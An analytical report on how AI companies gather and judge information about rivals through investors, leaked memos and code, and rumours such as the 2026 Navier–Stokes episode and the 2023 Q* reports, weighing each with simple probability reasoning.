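Outsiders can seldom check how well a barrier works, but the FTC study offers a hint. One provider had said publicly that separate teams decided on the investment in its AI partner and negotiated the partner's cloud contract. Yet documents suggested that several companies saw the two deals as linked, and one provider listed the cloud contract first among its reasons for the partnership. The teams may well have been separate, but senior executives would normally oversee both.

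A partner may also keep receiving information after it leaves the boardroom. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but a spokesperson said it would keep receiving information through regular meetings.

Sam Altman said under oath in 2025 that OpenAI had not issued a general ban on investing in its rivals, but that investors with continuing access to its confidential information would lose that access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor. This limits what those investors can learn later, but they keep the information they already have. A total ban would be hard to enforce now, because most large investors want stakes across the industry. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicts that most institutions will spread their money across the big AI companies.

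Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. This may also reduce what its data centre providers can see, though chipmakers would still know what it ordered.

### Why investors' gossip leans one way

Investors have a strong reason to praise the companies they own stakes in. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion in June 2026, Bishop reports. In the second quarter alone, it raised the value of its preferred shares by $50.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. When a company is about to go public, a rumour that it has something extraordinary can make its existing investors richer. These investors may sincerely believe what they say, since they invested because they believed in the company, and much of what they know comes from executives who want more of their money.

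A rival should therefore give little weight to an investor's enthusiasm. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic has an unreleased model far better than any on the market, and then hears an Anthropic investor call the next model astonishing. The investor might be 90% likely to say this if Anthropic has such a model and 60% likely to say it if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so OpenAI should raise its estimate only to about 39%.

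Bad news from the same person would be much stronger evidence. Suppose OpenAI also thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is a disappointment. The investor might have a 20% chance of admitting this if it were true, and only a 2% chance of saying so if it were false. That likelihood ratio of 10 would raise OpenAI's estimate to about 81%.

Several investors can also repeat the same error, because a company raising money gives much the same presentation to all of them. A rival that hears the same claim from five investors may be hearing what one executive told all five.

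Investors have different incentives. One that hopes to buy more shares cheaply has reason to keep good news quiet, while one with stakes in two rivals may talk up both. Even in formal accounts, Cape Fear Advisors found, Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion, though companies using different methods can honestly reach different values.

Investors' payments are more reliable evidence of a company's progress than their praise. *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic's IPO* (Liyanage, 2026) reports that Alphabet has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic on condition that Anthropic reaches performance milestones. A rival that learned Alphabet had paid an instalment would have good evidence that Anthropic had met a target, because Alphabet would not owe the money otherwise. But Anthropic keeps the targets secret, so the rival would not know how impressive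 that was.

### How often does this information leak?

Contracts and official documents show that partners have access to a great deal of information. Public evidence that partners leak it is much rarer. Conversations leave few records, as in the court cases, and nobody has looked very hard for leaks. The FTC's staff studied the terms of partnerships but did not try to trace where information went afterwards.

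The clearest recent leak was of financial details from Anthropic's prospectus. The company submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026. Parekh reports that details emerged on 20 October, including an $80.7 billion loss in the first half of the year and computing costs that could reach $750 billion. Anthropic published the prospectus six days later, so the leak gave less than a week's advance notice. The bankers and lawyers working on the offering may have known many of the details for months. It is not publicly known who leaked them, or whether the source was one of Anthropic's partners.

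The computing figure also shows how easily a number's meaning can change from one report to the next. After reading the published prospectus, Forlini put Anthropic's planned spending at up to $567 billion, Bishop counted more than $750 billion in deals, and Sean reported $276 billion in firm commitments to three clouds. These totals count different things. A rival who heard only that Anthropic was spending "hundreds of billions" on computing would have been correctly informed, but couldn't have worked out from that when the chips would arrive.

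Drafts can also reveal information that a company later removes. The research firm PitchBook saw an earlier version of SpaceX's prospectus, which put the cost of building the first two parts of Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX removed the figure from a later version, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. The figure would have been useful to a competitor planning its own data centre, but not for predicting how good Grok 5 would be.

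## Leaked documents compared with later facts

A leaked document can really come from the company and still be wrong. A memo is good evidence of what its author believed or wanted colleagues to believe, and a draft announcement is good evidence of what a company planned to tell its customers. It can take years to find out whether the contents are true.

Five leaks from 2023 to 2026 are now old enough to check, at least in part. All of them became public, so rivals could not read them earlier than anyone else. Advance notice here means the time between the leak and the company's own announcement of the same facts.

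### Google's "no moat" memo

On 4 May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document whose author argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an advantage that competitors cannot easily erode. Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* that an anonymous person had shared the document on a public Discord server. They had verified that it was authentic but disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer.

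Sernau argued that developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, were overtaking both companies, doing things with $100 and a small model that Google struggled to do with $10 million and a model about 40 times larger. Sernau also thought giant models were slowing Google down, and predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, and that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed its approach.

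Some of the evidence was weak even then. The $100 paid only for adapting a model that Meta had already trained at its own expense. The claim that Vicuna, an open model, had reached "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard relied on grading by GPT-4, a method Sernau admitted was suspect. Another open model, Koala, seemed close to ChatGPT because users preferred it or had no preference in more than half of comparisons. Since that figure includes ties, ChatGPT could still have won many more comparisons than it lost.

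Sernau's forecast was partly right. Open models have stayed fairly close to the best private ones, as Shlegeris observes. But customers still pay for restricted models. By March 2026 Anthropic, which does not let anyone download Claude, had a reported revenue of $19 billion a year, according to VentureBeat (2026). Google also kept building large private models, and by late 2025 one of them had alarmed OpenAI. Shlegeris suspects that open models owe much to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Vicuna's developers had already trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. If open models depend on private ones in this way, their developers will find it easier to follow private models than to overtake them.

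Patel and Ahmad warned that the memo was one employee's opinion. An OpenAI manager who took it for Google's official view would have been badly misled about Google's plans. Demis Hassabis later told The Verge, in an interview that techyes also carries, that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. None of these accounts describes a rival changing its plans because of the memo.

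Because Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies, Sernau also assumed that rivals knew everything Google knew. This assumption suited his argument, since Google would lose little by publishing more if its secrets were getting out anyway.

The memo describes another leak, which had a much faster effect. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, a week after Meta had begun giving researchers access to it. By Sernau's timeline, developers had it running on a MacBook about two weeks later, and Vicuna, a model based on LLaMA, appeared the next day. People could use the weights at once, whether or not they believed Meta's claims about them, while a memo is useful only to a reader who can judge whether its author is right.

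### Reports of GPT-4's design

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its design. In June, George Hotz, the podcast guest Shawn Wang mentioned, said the model was a mixture of experts. Such a model contains several smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each piece of text, which makes a very large model cheaper to run.

Hotz said that GPT-4 had eight experts with 220 billion parameters, or weights, each. In July SemiAnalysis reported 16 experts of about 111 billion, two of which worked on any given piece of text. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) describes both versions. Both come to roughly 1.8 trillion parameters in total, but they cannot both be right about how OpenAI divided them.

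SemiAnalysis also reported that GPT-4 had 120 layers and that OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) at a cost of around $63 million. These claims are specific enough to check, but only OpenAI could do so, and it made no statement when the reports appeared. The Decoder described the July report as confirming most of what Hotz had said. The report could only confirm his claims if its sources were independent of his, and *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) mentions only "many sources".

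In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned a "GPT-MoE" model with 1.8 trillion parameters in a talk. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) suggested that he had accidentally revealed GPT-4's size. Nvidia supplies the chips OpenAI uses, so its staff might well have known. But the figure had been circulating for nine months by then, and Nvidia could have taken it from earlier reports. The parameter count is probably about right, but the number of experts and the training cost remain unconfirmed.

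The best evidence that a rival had heard about the design comes from Soumith Chintala, who co-created the programming library PyTorch and worked at Meta at the time. He replied to the news on Twitter that he "might have heard the same", and guessed that such information was "passed around but no one wants to say it out loud". His reply suggests that at least one researcher at a competitor had heard about the design privately before Hotz made it public. It does not show how much earlier that was, or whether anyone at Meta acted on the information.

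Patel and Wong say that SemiAnalysis had outlined the design in January 2023, about seven weeks before GPT-4's release. The detailed figures came out four months after the release, and nearly a year after OpenAI had finished pretraining the model. The idea of combining experts was almost 30 years old, and Google had already used it in its Switch Transformer language model. The new information for rivals was that OpenAI had apparently made it work in a leading product. Patel and Wong expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others to match GPT-4 soon, because they thought its design could be replicated.

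### Two leaks from Anthropic in one week

On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left unpublished files where anyone could find them. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they included a draft blog post about an unreleased model and plans for a private retreat for chief executives. Quartz reports that one of two security researchers who examined the files for Fortune counted nearly 3,000. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up a publishing tool and closed off access after Fortune contacted the company.

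The draft called the model Claude Mythos and described it as an unprecedented cybersecurity risk. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that some customers were already trying it. Fortune (2026) reports that a spokesperson called it "a step change" and the most capable model the company had built. Anthropic announced the model in April, so the leak gave rivals less than five weeks' notice.

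The leaked draft was accurate about the model's existence and name. Its claims about the model's strength call for more caution because a draft announcement is also marketing, and a company that warns customers about its model's dangerous abilities also tells them the model is powerful. The spokesperson's remark added little independent support because it came from the same company. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model's release at first was better evidence because it meant giving up sales, though a restricted launch can also attract attention.

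"A step change" is too vague to check without a scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic combined Mythos's results on many tests into a single score, using a statistical method that estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is. A score like this can show whether a new model has improved more than the earlier trend would predict. However, outsiders could not repeat the whole calculation because some of the tests were Anthropic's own.

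The draft used a second name, "Capybara". A rival who heard the two names from different people might have thought Anthropic had two new models.

Five days after the first report, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Companies usually scramble such code before distributing it, but Anthropic included a file that reversed the scrambling and exposed about 512,000 lines. The company told TechSpot (2026) that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error" and had exposed no sensitive customer data. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) reports a similar mistake in 2025, so rivals may already have seen an earlier version.

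The leaked code was the product itself, so there were no marketing claims to discount. It was the code for the software that connects Claude to a programmer's files and commands, not for the model. VentureBeat called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". A competitor could study the software's design, but would still need a model good enough to run in it, and could not easily tell which other designs Anthropic had tried and dropped.

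*Inside Claude Code* reports that the code also contained references to possible future features called Kairos and autoDream. These references show that Anthropic's engineers had been working on the features, but not that the company would release them.

People had made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub by the time Anthropic took it down. That number doesn't show whether rivals used the code, because a competitor's engineers could have read it without making a public copy and would have had little reason to say so.

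### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red". The Information obtained the memo and was the first to report it. According to Goldman (2025), Altman was reacting to Google's new Gemini 3 model and to growing competition from companies including Anthropic and Meta. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and AI agents.

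The memo's three kinds of claim deserve different amounts of trust. Altman's instructions to delay certain projects are good evidence of what OpenAI was about to do, because staff would follow them. His promise of a new reasoning model the following week was easy to check, and OpenAI did release GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Daily Upside's *Behind Sam Altman's 'Code Red' Response to OpenAI Competitors' Gains* reports that he also promised the model would beat Gemini. A chief executive trying to encourage worried staff has reason to say this, and whether it is true depends on the tests used.

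The phrase "code red" may also sound more alarming than it was. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said that the company had declared code reds before to focus people on a single goal (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, Bloomberg, 2025). He had his own reason to make it sound routine, however. Suppose OpenAI has a 60% chance of declaring a code red in a month when its leaders fear losing their position, and a 20% chance in any other month. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a rival that thought there was a 30% chance that OpenAI's leaders were afraid should raise its estimate to about 56%. The memo would have been much stronger evidence if OpenAI had never used the phrase for anything less serious.

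Of the five cases, this one most clearly shows a company changing its plans because of a rival. But OpenAI was mainly reacting to a public release that its staff could test themselves. Google's "code red" three years earlier was also a response to a public product, ChatGPT. In November 2025, around the time Gemini 3 came out, Altman had warned staff in another memo to expect "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". He may have heard in advance how good Gemini 3 was, but the memo and the release were too close together to tell.

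### The five cases side by side

| Leak | Was it true? | Was it specific? | How early was it? | What did rivals do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google memo | Authentic, but the forecast was only partly right | Yes about costs, no about when open models would win | Not applicable to a forecast | No reported change of plan |
| GPT-4's design | Total size probably right, details unconfirmed | Very | Outline seven weeks before release, figures four months after | A Meta researcher may have heard it privately |
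| Claude Mythos draft | Right about name and existence, strength harder to judge | Yes about the name | Less than five weeks | No reported change of plan |
| Claude Code | Authentic code, future features uncertain | Very | None for the released tool, unknown for new features | Unknown, though the code spread widely |
| "Code red" memo | Authentic, and the new model arrived on time | Yes about the delays and the release | About ten days for the new model | Google's response is unknown |

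These cases cannot show how reliable leaks are in general. Four of them involve authentic documents or code, but they were included partly because journalists or the companies themselves had confirmed them. The list would not include a forged memo that a reporter threw away, or a real one that reached only a competitor. Even a random sample of four would be too small. If a quarter of all leaked documents were forgeries, all four would still be authentic about 32% of the time.

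The sample probably also overstates how dramatic leaked material is. Reporters would have been less likely to publish a Google memo saying that everything was going roughly to plan. Two of the five leaks came from the same company in the same week, so they are weak evidence about how often other companies make such mistakes.

### What outsiders got wrong about Claude's training

A company can also show how accurate outsiders' guesses were by disclosing the actual number. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports.

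Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, originally guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train its Opus 4 models. In a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, Nesov wrote that the true number may have been about a quarter of that. Nesov cut the estimate of the chips used by only half, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s to about 25,000, because the original guess had also assumed that Anthropic used less precise calculations, which a chip can do about twice as fast.

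Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Someone who used that total to estimate the computing behind any one model could easily guess too high, because a company also needs computers to serve customers and run experiments.

Competitors could overestimate Anthropic's computing power without overestimating its progress, because anyone could test the released Claude models. A competitor that believed the public estimates would have attributed too much of the models' ability to Anthropic's chips and too little to its training methods. It might then have bought more chips when it needed better methods.

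Kaplan has an interest in a low figure, because it makes Anthropic look efficient. Nesov points out that the statement covers only "most" models and is consistent with Mythos having used more. The statement also concerns public estimates, and Anthropic's cloud providers may have had better information.

A rival can misjudge a model's capabilities even from an accurate number. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because Anthropic had improved them with later training. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in measured capabilities. If only OpenAI's loss figures had leaked, a rival could easily have concluded that OpenAI was about to pull far ahead.

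## Rumoured breakthroughs and how rivals reacted

A rumour is less useful to a rival than a leaked document, because the rival usually can't check the wording or find out who started it. Rumours are also harder to study afterwards, because researchers need to know what people were saying, when a rival heard it, what was true at the time and what the rival did next, and companies seldom reveal any of this. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it explained why it had set thousands of AI agents to work on some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

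### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blow-up. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems and offers $1 million for an answer. The Euler equations are a simpler version for fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. They carry no prize, but many mathematicians saw them as a step towards Navier–Stokes. Either problem is "forced" if an outside force acts on the fluid. Blow-up without such a force is a stronger result.

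Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had worked on these problems for about a year with AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two sides' published accounts give the following dates:

- 15 August 2026. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. A week later they had verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.
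- 28 August. OpenAI began training a new internal model, which did unusually well at mathematics.
- 1 September. OpenAI's researchers heard that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and decided to try the new model on all the open ones.
- 3 September. Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to say that the work behind the rumour was probably his and Alpöge's. He did not say which problem they had solved.
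- 5 September. OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, about 88 hours after the first agents started.
- 6 September. OpenAI finished verifying the proof in Lean, told Buckmaster about it, and learned that he and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes.
- 7 September. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results just before midnight.
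- 8 September. OpenAI published its proof about 12 hours later.

OpenAI started its first agents within about a day of the rumour. Counting back 88 hours from 5 September puts the start no later than the morning of 2 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) cites both the rumour and the "step change" in the new model's performance as reasons for the effort.

At first the agents worked on every open Millennium problem, a few other important questions and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle one of the easier questions, showing that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. This persuaded OpenAI that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so it moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents working at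 once. Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, about 43% of them on Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. They also said a customer would have paid $15 million for similar work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*.

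### What was true when OpenAI heard it

Nobody had solved a Millennium problem by 1 September. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a verified proof for forced Euler and, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, an unverified one for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. The rumour was right about a major advance on a famous question, and at least some versions named the right field. But people had exaggerated progress towards solving one Millennium problem into solutions to two.

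It is also debatable whether the advance was Anthropic's. Buckmaster described the work as a personal collaboration without any agreement with either man's employer. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof, and that Alpöge's posts on X led OpenAI to think the project was at least partly Anthropic's. Both accounts could be true, since an employee can use tools available only to employees on a private project.

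Buckmaster traced the rumour back through a colleague at his institute to an analyst in Britain, who had heard it from someone else. By the time it reached Buckmaster, people disagreed about which problem was involved. OpenAI heard that two problems had been solved, while Sam Altman later spoke of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one.

A public version went much further when a post by Andrew Curran stating that "Claude has solved the Navier-Stokes equations" drew more than 2.5 million views, according to *Terence Tao pushes back on Claude Navier-stokes rumor* (Cole, 2026). The prominent mathematician Terence Tao may have accidentally added to the excitement. On 3 September, he had written that the problems "remain open for now", but that a mainly AI-generated solution was becoming more realistic (Tao, 2026). He later had to explain that he had been discussing a hypothetical case.

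Cole's article was a sensible warning about a claim without evidence, but it was already out of date when it appeared in the early hours of 8 September. OpenAI's agents had solved the problem more than two days earlier, and Tao (2026) had praised Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof as a "remarkable achievement" about two hours before the article appeared. A reader who believed the rumour would have been closer to the truth than one who concluded from the article that nothing important had happened. Later in the week, The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) was still reporting talk of two problems.

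### The dispute between Buckmaster and OpenAI

Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI received more than a rumour. By 3 September Alpöge had received tips that someone had given OpenAI information about their progress. When OpenAI's staff told Buckmaster that the company's proof used an outside force, he found it "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route and doubted that a model would choose it within days.

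Buckmaster and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage in which Buckmaster writes that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but that he got no answer when he asked again about training. He adds that he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone. He has called for an independent investigation.

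OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also says Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If so, the breakthrough of 15 August could not have influenced it, though the pair's earlier work might have.

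OpenAI's account includes an innocent explanation for the use of an outside force. The official Millennium problem has four versions, and the two that ask for a blow-up allow a smooth force. OpenAI gave all four versions to different groups of agents. The agents could also read a saved copy of the internet, and the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been publishing on forced blow-up for several years. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on that work.

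OpenAI solved Euler without a force and by quite different means, according to Bubeck, but its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports. This similarity is only weak evidence that the pair's drafts influenced OpenAI's model, because two teams that build on the same published papers are likely to produce similar proofs even if neither has seen the other's drafts. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists facts that would do more to settle the question: which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

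The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked to remove Alpöge as an author, and that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck says that he "never ever" tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Bubeck apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. He says he made it after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he withdrew it at once.

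Both men describe a proposal in which Buckmaster would write up OpenAI's result without Alpöge. They disagree about whether Bubeck wanted anything more, and no outsider heard the calls. In his first message, Bubeck had offered Buckmaster and Alpöge "all the academic accolades" because he mistakenly believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. OpenAI still recognises their priority on forced Euler.

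### What OpenAI gained from a false rumour

Disputed drafts aside, the rumour mainly gave OpenAI a reason to try the problem and very little information about how to solve it. A researcher who hears that a rival's AI has solved a famous problem may conclude that such problems are now within reach, and OpenAI had a new model to test this with. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote.

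OpenAI would probably have tried its new model on famous mathematics problems eventually. The rumour better explains why it began that week and on such a scale. OpenAI gives both causes but does not say how much each contributed.

The rumour was a false alarm, since it overstated the rival's progress and OpenAI acted on it. OpenAI still got a real proof of something harder than what the rival had done, because it could test the idea without knowing whether the rumour was true. If the problem had been too hard for the agents, they would have failed and the company would have lost some money. A company that cuts safety testing short because of a rumour has no such test to show it was mistaken. OpenAI says it kept its usual safeguards for testing frontier models throughout, and it did not release the model.

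OpenAI might have learned what the pair had really proved before its agents finished. Bubeck says that Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee on 2 September. When Buckmaster wrote the next day, the OpenAI mathematician answered that any details would be useful "to avoid competing here", and Buckmaster suggested talking the following week. He had good reason to be careful, because correcting the rumour would have meant telling a company with far more computing power exactly what he was working on. Bubeck says that once the two sides talked, he wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes, but did not know how to give access to Alpöge, an Anthropic employee.

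The reaction to the rumour also affected Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had wanted weeks to turn their AI-generated proofs into readable papers. Tao wrote that they "had to release far earlier than planned", and Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the Euler paper, calling it "AI slop". Live Science reports that Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a big problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to finish it first. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas. If they stop, companies will have less reliable information about one another's mathematics and will depend more on rumours.

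### Two real proofs in November

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released proofs of two Millennium problems. One, written with Buckmaster, shows that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is a stronger result than OpenAI's. The other proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, is of the Riemann hypothesis, an old conjecture about prime numbers.

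The September rumour that Anthropic had two solutions was false on 1 September, even though an Anthropic employee had two by the end of November. It was almost certainly not an early report of the Riemann hypothesis proof, because Alpöge's published timeline of that work runs from 6 October to 16 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The timeline for Navier–Stokes is less clear. The pair were already working towards a proof in September, so the rumour may have reflected what they hoped to prove, but they had not yet proved it.

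Alpöge's timeline begins with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and Alpöge had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis 41 days later. Unlike the September rumour, which had only given OpenAI a reason to start, the published result gave a rival something to build on.

The Riemann proof seems to have remained secret until Alpöge announced it. Shortly before, the forecasting site Metaculus still put the likely date of a proof at around 2035. Some rivals may have heard about the proof privately, but apparently no rumour of it reached the public. An earlier public rumour of a Millennium Prize proof had been false.

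The pair published in a hurry again. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Navier–Stokes paper still needed work to become a properly written proof, and that the Riemann proof existed only as Lean code. Alpöge released the Riemann proof four days after the last date on the timeline. In September, Buckmaster had told OpenAI that he did not want readers to see a formal certificate before a readable argument. The pair may have grown more afraid that someone would overtake them, though a proof of such a famous conjecture would be hard to hold back anyway.

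### Q* and o1

The best-known earlier rumour was about OpenAI itself. On 22 November 2023, in the week that its board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The report relied on two unnamed sources. One said that some at OpenAI thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. The same source said that Q* could solve certain mathematics problems, though only at the level of a schoolchild.

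Reuters had not seen the letter and could not check what Q* could do. The Verge soon quoted another unnamed person, who said the board had never received such a letter and research progress played no part in Altman's dismissal. Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak". His wording suggests some real information had leaked, but it does not confirm any particular claim.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and that September OpenAI released a preview of the resulting reasoning model, o1. OpenAI said o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the mathematics Olympiad, compared with 13% for its previous model. The first reports about Q* had therefore been right that OpenAI had a new method and that it was good at mathematics. They appeared ten months before the preview, which was much more notice than any of the leaks from Anthropic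 gave.

OpenAI sold o1 as a product, and it did not threaten humanity, contrary to the most dramatic claim about Q*. But the researchers who saw a breakthrough were right about its importance, since other leading companies soon built reasoning models too. A rival that ignored all the reports about Q* because of the talk of danger would have missed an important change in the field.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed most of the discussion of Q* as a "deluge of complete nonsense". He guessed that Q* was OpenAI's attempt to make language models plan, which he said nearly every top lab was working on. He was right that there was a serious research project behind the hype, but his remark also made OpenAI's work sound ordinary.

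The reports did not explain how Q* worked, so people looked for clues in its name. Many guessed that it combined two older techniques: Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, and A*, a search method for finding the shortest path. The guess about reinforcement learning was roughly right, since OpenAI has said that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. The guess about search could have wasted a lot of a rival's time. DeepSeek later reported that it had tried a form of search while developing its reasoning model, R1, and failed to make it work well.

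No rival is known to have released a comparable model in the ten months between the Q* reports and o1. The first came about ten weeks after o1, when DeepSeek released a preview of R1, and Google released an experimental reasoning model the following month. This suggests that seeing the product helped rivals much more than hearing about it had. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because DeepSeek had already published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, before o1 appeared.

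### What OpenAI believed about its rivals

Shlegeris remarked that OpenAI wrongly assumed others knew its reasoning method, and Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at Redwood Research, has given a more detailed account. A source Greenblatt considers credible told him that OpenAI's employees thought other top companies had already worked out something similar, when in fact those companies were substantially behind. OpenAI therefore did not expect releasing o1 to help its rivals as much as it did.

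Greenblatt infers that employees at AI companies may be very bad at judging how far along their rivals are, and may think they are in a close race when they are not. OpenAI's staff might accidentally speed up the field by releasing something they assume everyone else already has. Greenblatt also vaguely recalls a second case, at either OpenAI or Google DeepMind, in which a similar mistake led to a release that would not otherwise have happened.

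The evidence for this is thin. Greenblatt's source is anonymous, and Shlegeris gives no source. The two are colleagues who discuss the same subjects and may well have heard it from the same person, so it is risky to count their accounts as independent evidence. The release dates support the claim that rivals were behind, but they are not evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed. OpenAI has not confirmed the account. The evidence for the second case is weaker, because Greenblatt was unsure which company it involved.

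If the account is right, rivals had heard about Q* but underestimated it, and OpenAI overestimated its rivals. Remarks like LeCun's may have encouraged both mistakes. An OpenAI employee who read that nearly every top lab was working on planning could easily have concluded that they were all close to o1.

A reader asked Greenblatt what other companies had learned from o1's release that they could not have learned from the rumours. Greenblatt replied that people could use the model and study its behaviour, which revealed more than OpenAI's announcement did, and that rivals had not tried very hard to copy the work because they were unsure how important it was or how good the results were. In this sense OpenAI did keep o1 secret, as Buck and Anders write, even though newspapers had printed the project's name at the start.

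### The German bomb and the missile gap

AI companies' records from these years are still private, but governments have opened their archives on two older cases, so historians can check more thoroughly what people in those cases believed about a rival. Both involve government scientists and intelligence services in wartime or the Cold War. Governments have a stronger reason than companies to assume the worst, because underestimating an enemy may get people killed.

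Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, so the Allies had reason to fear a German atomic bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led part of the American bomb project, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. In August 1943 the physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller thought Germany might soon be making two bombs a month.

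Germany never made an atomic bomb. By early 1942 its army had given up hope of having one in time for the war, and its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans managed that December. Germany's last experimental reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch, would have needed about half as much uranium again to sustain one. The programme cost roughly a thousandth of the $2 billion that the United States spent.

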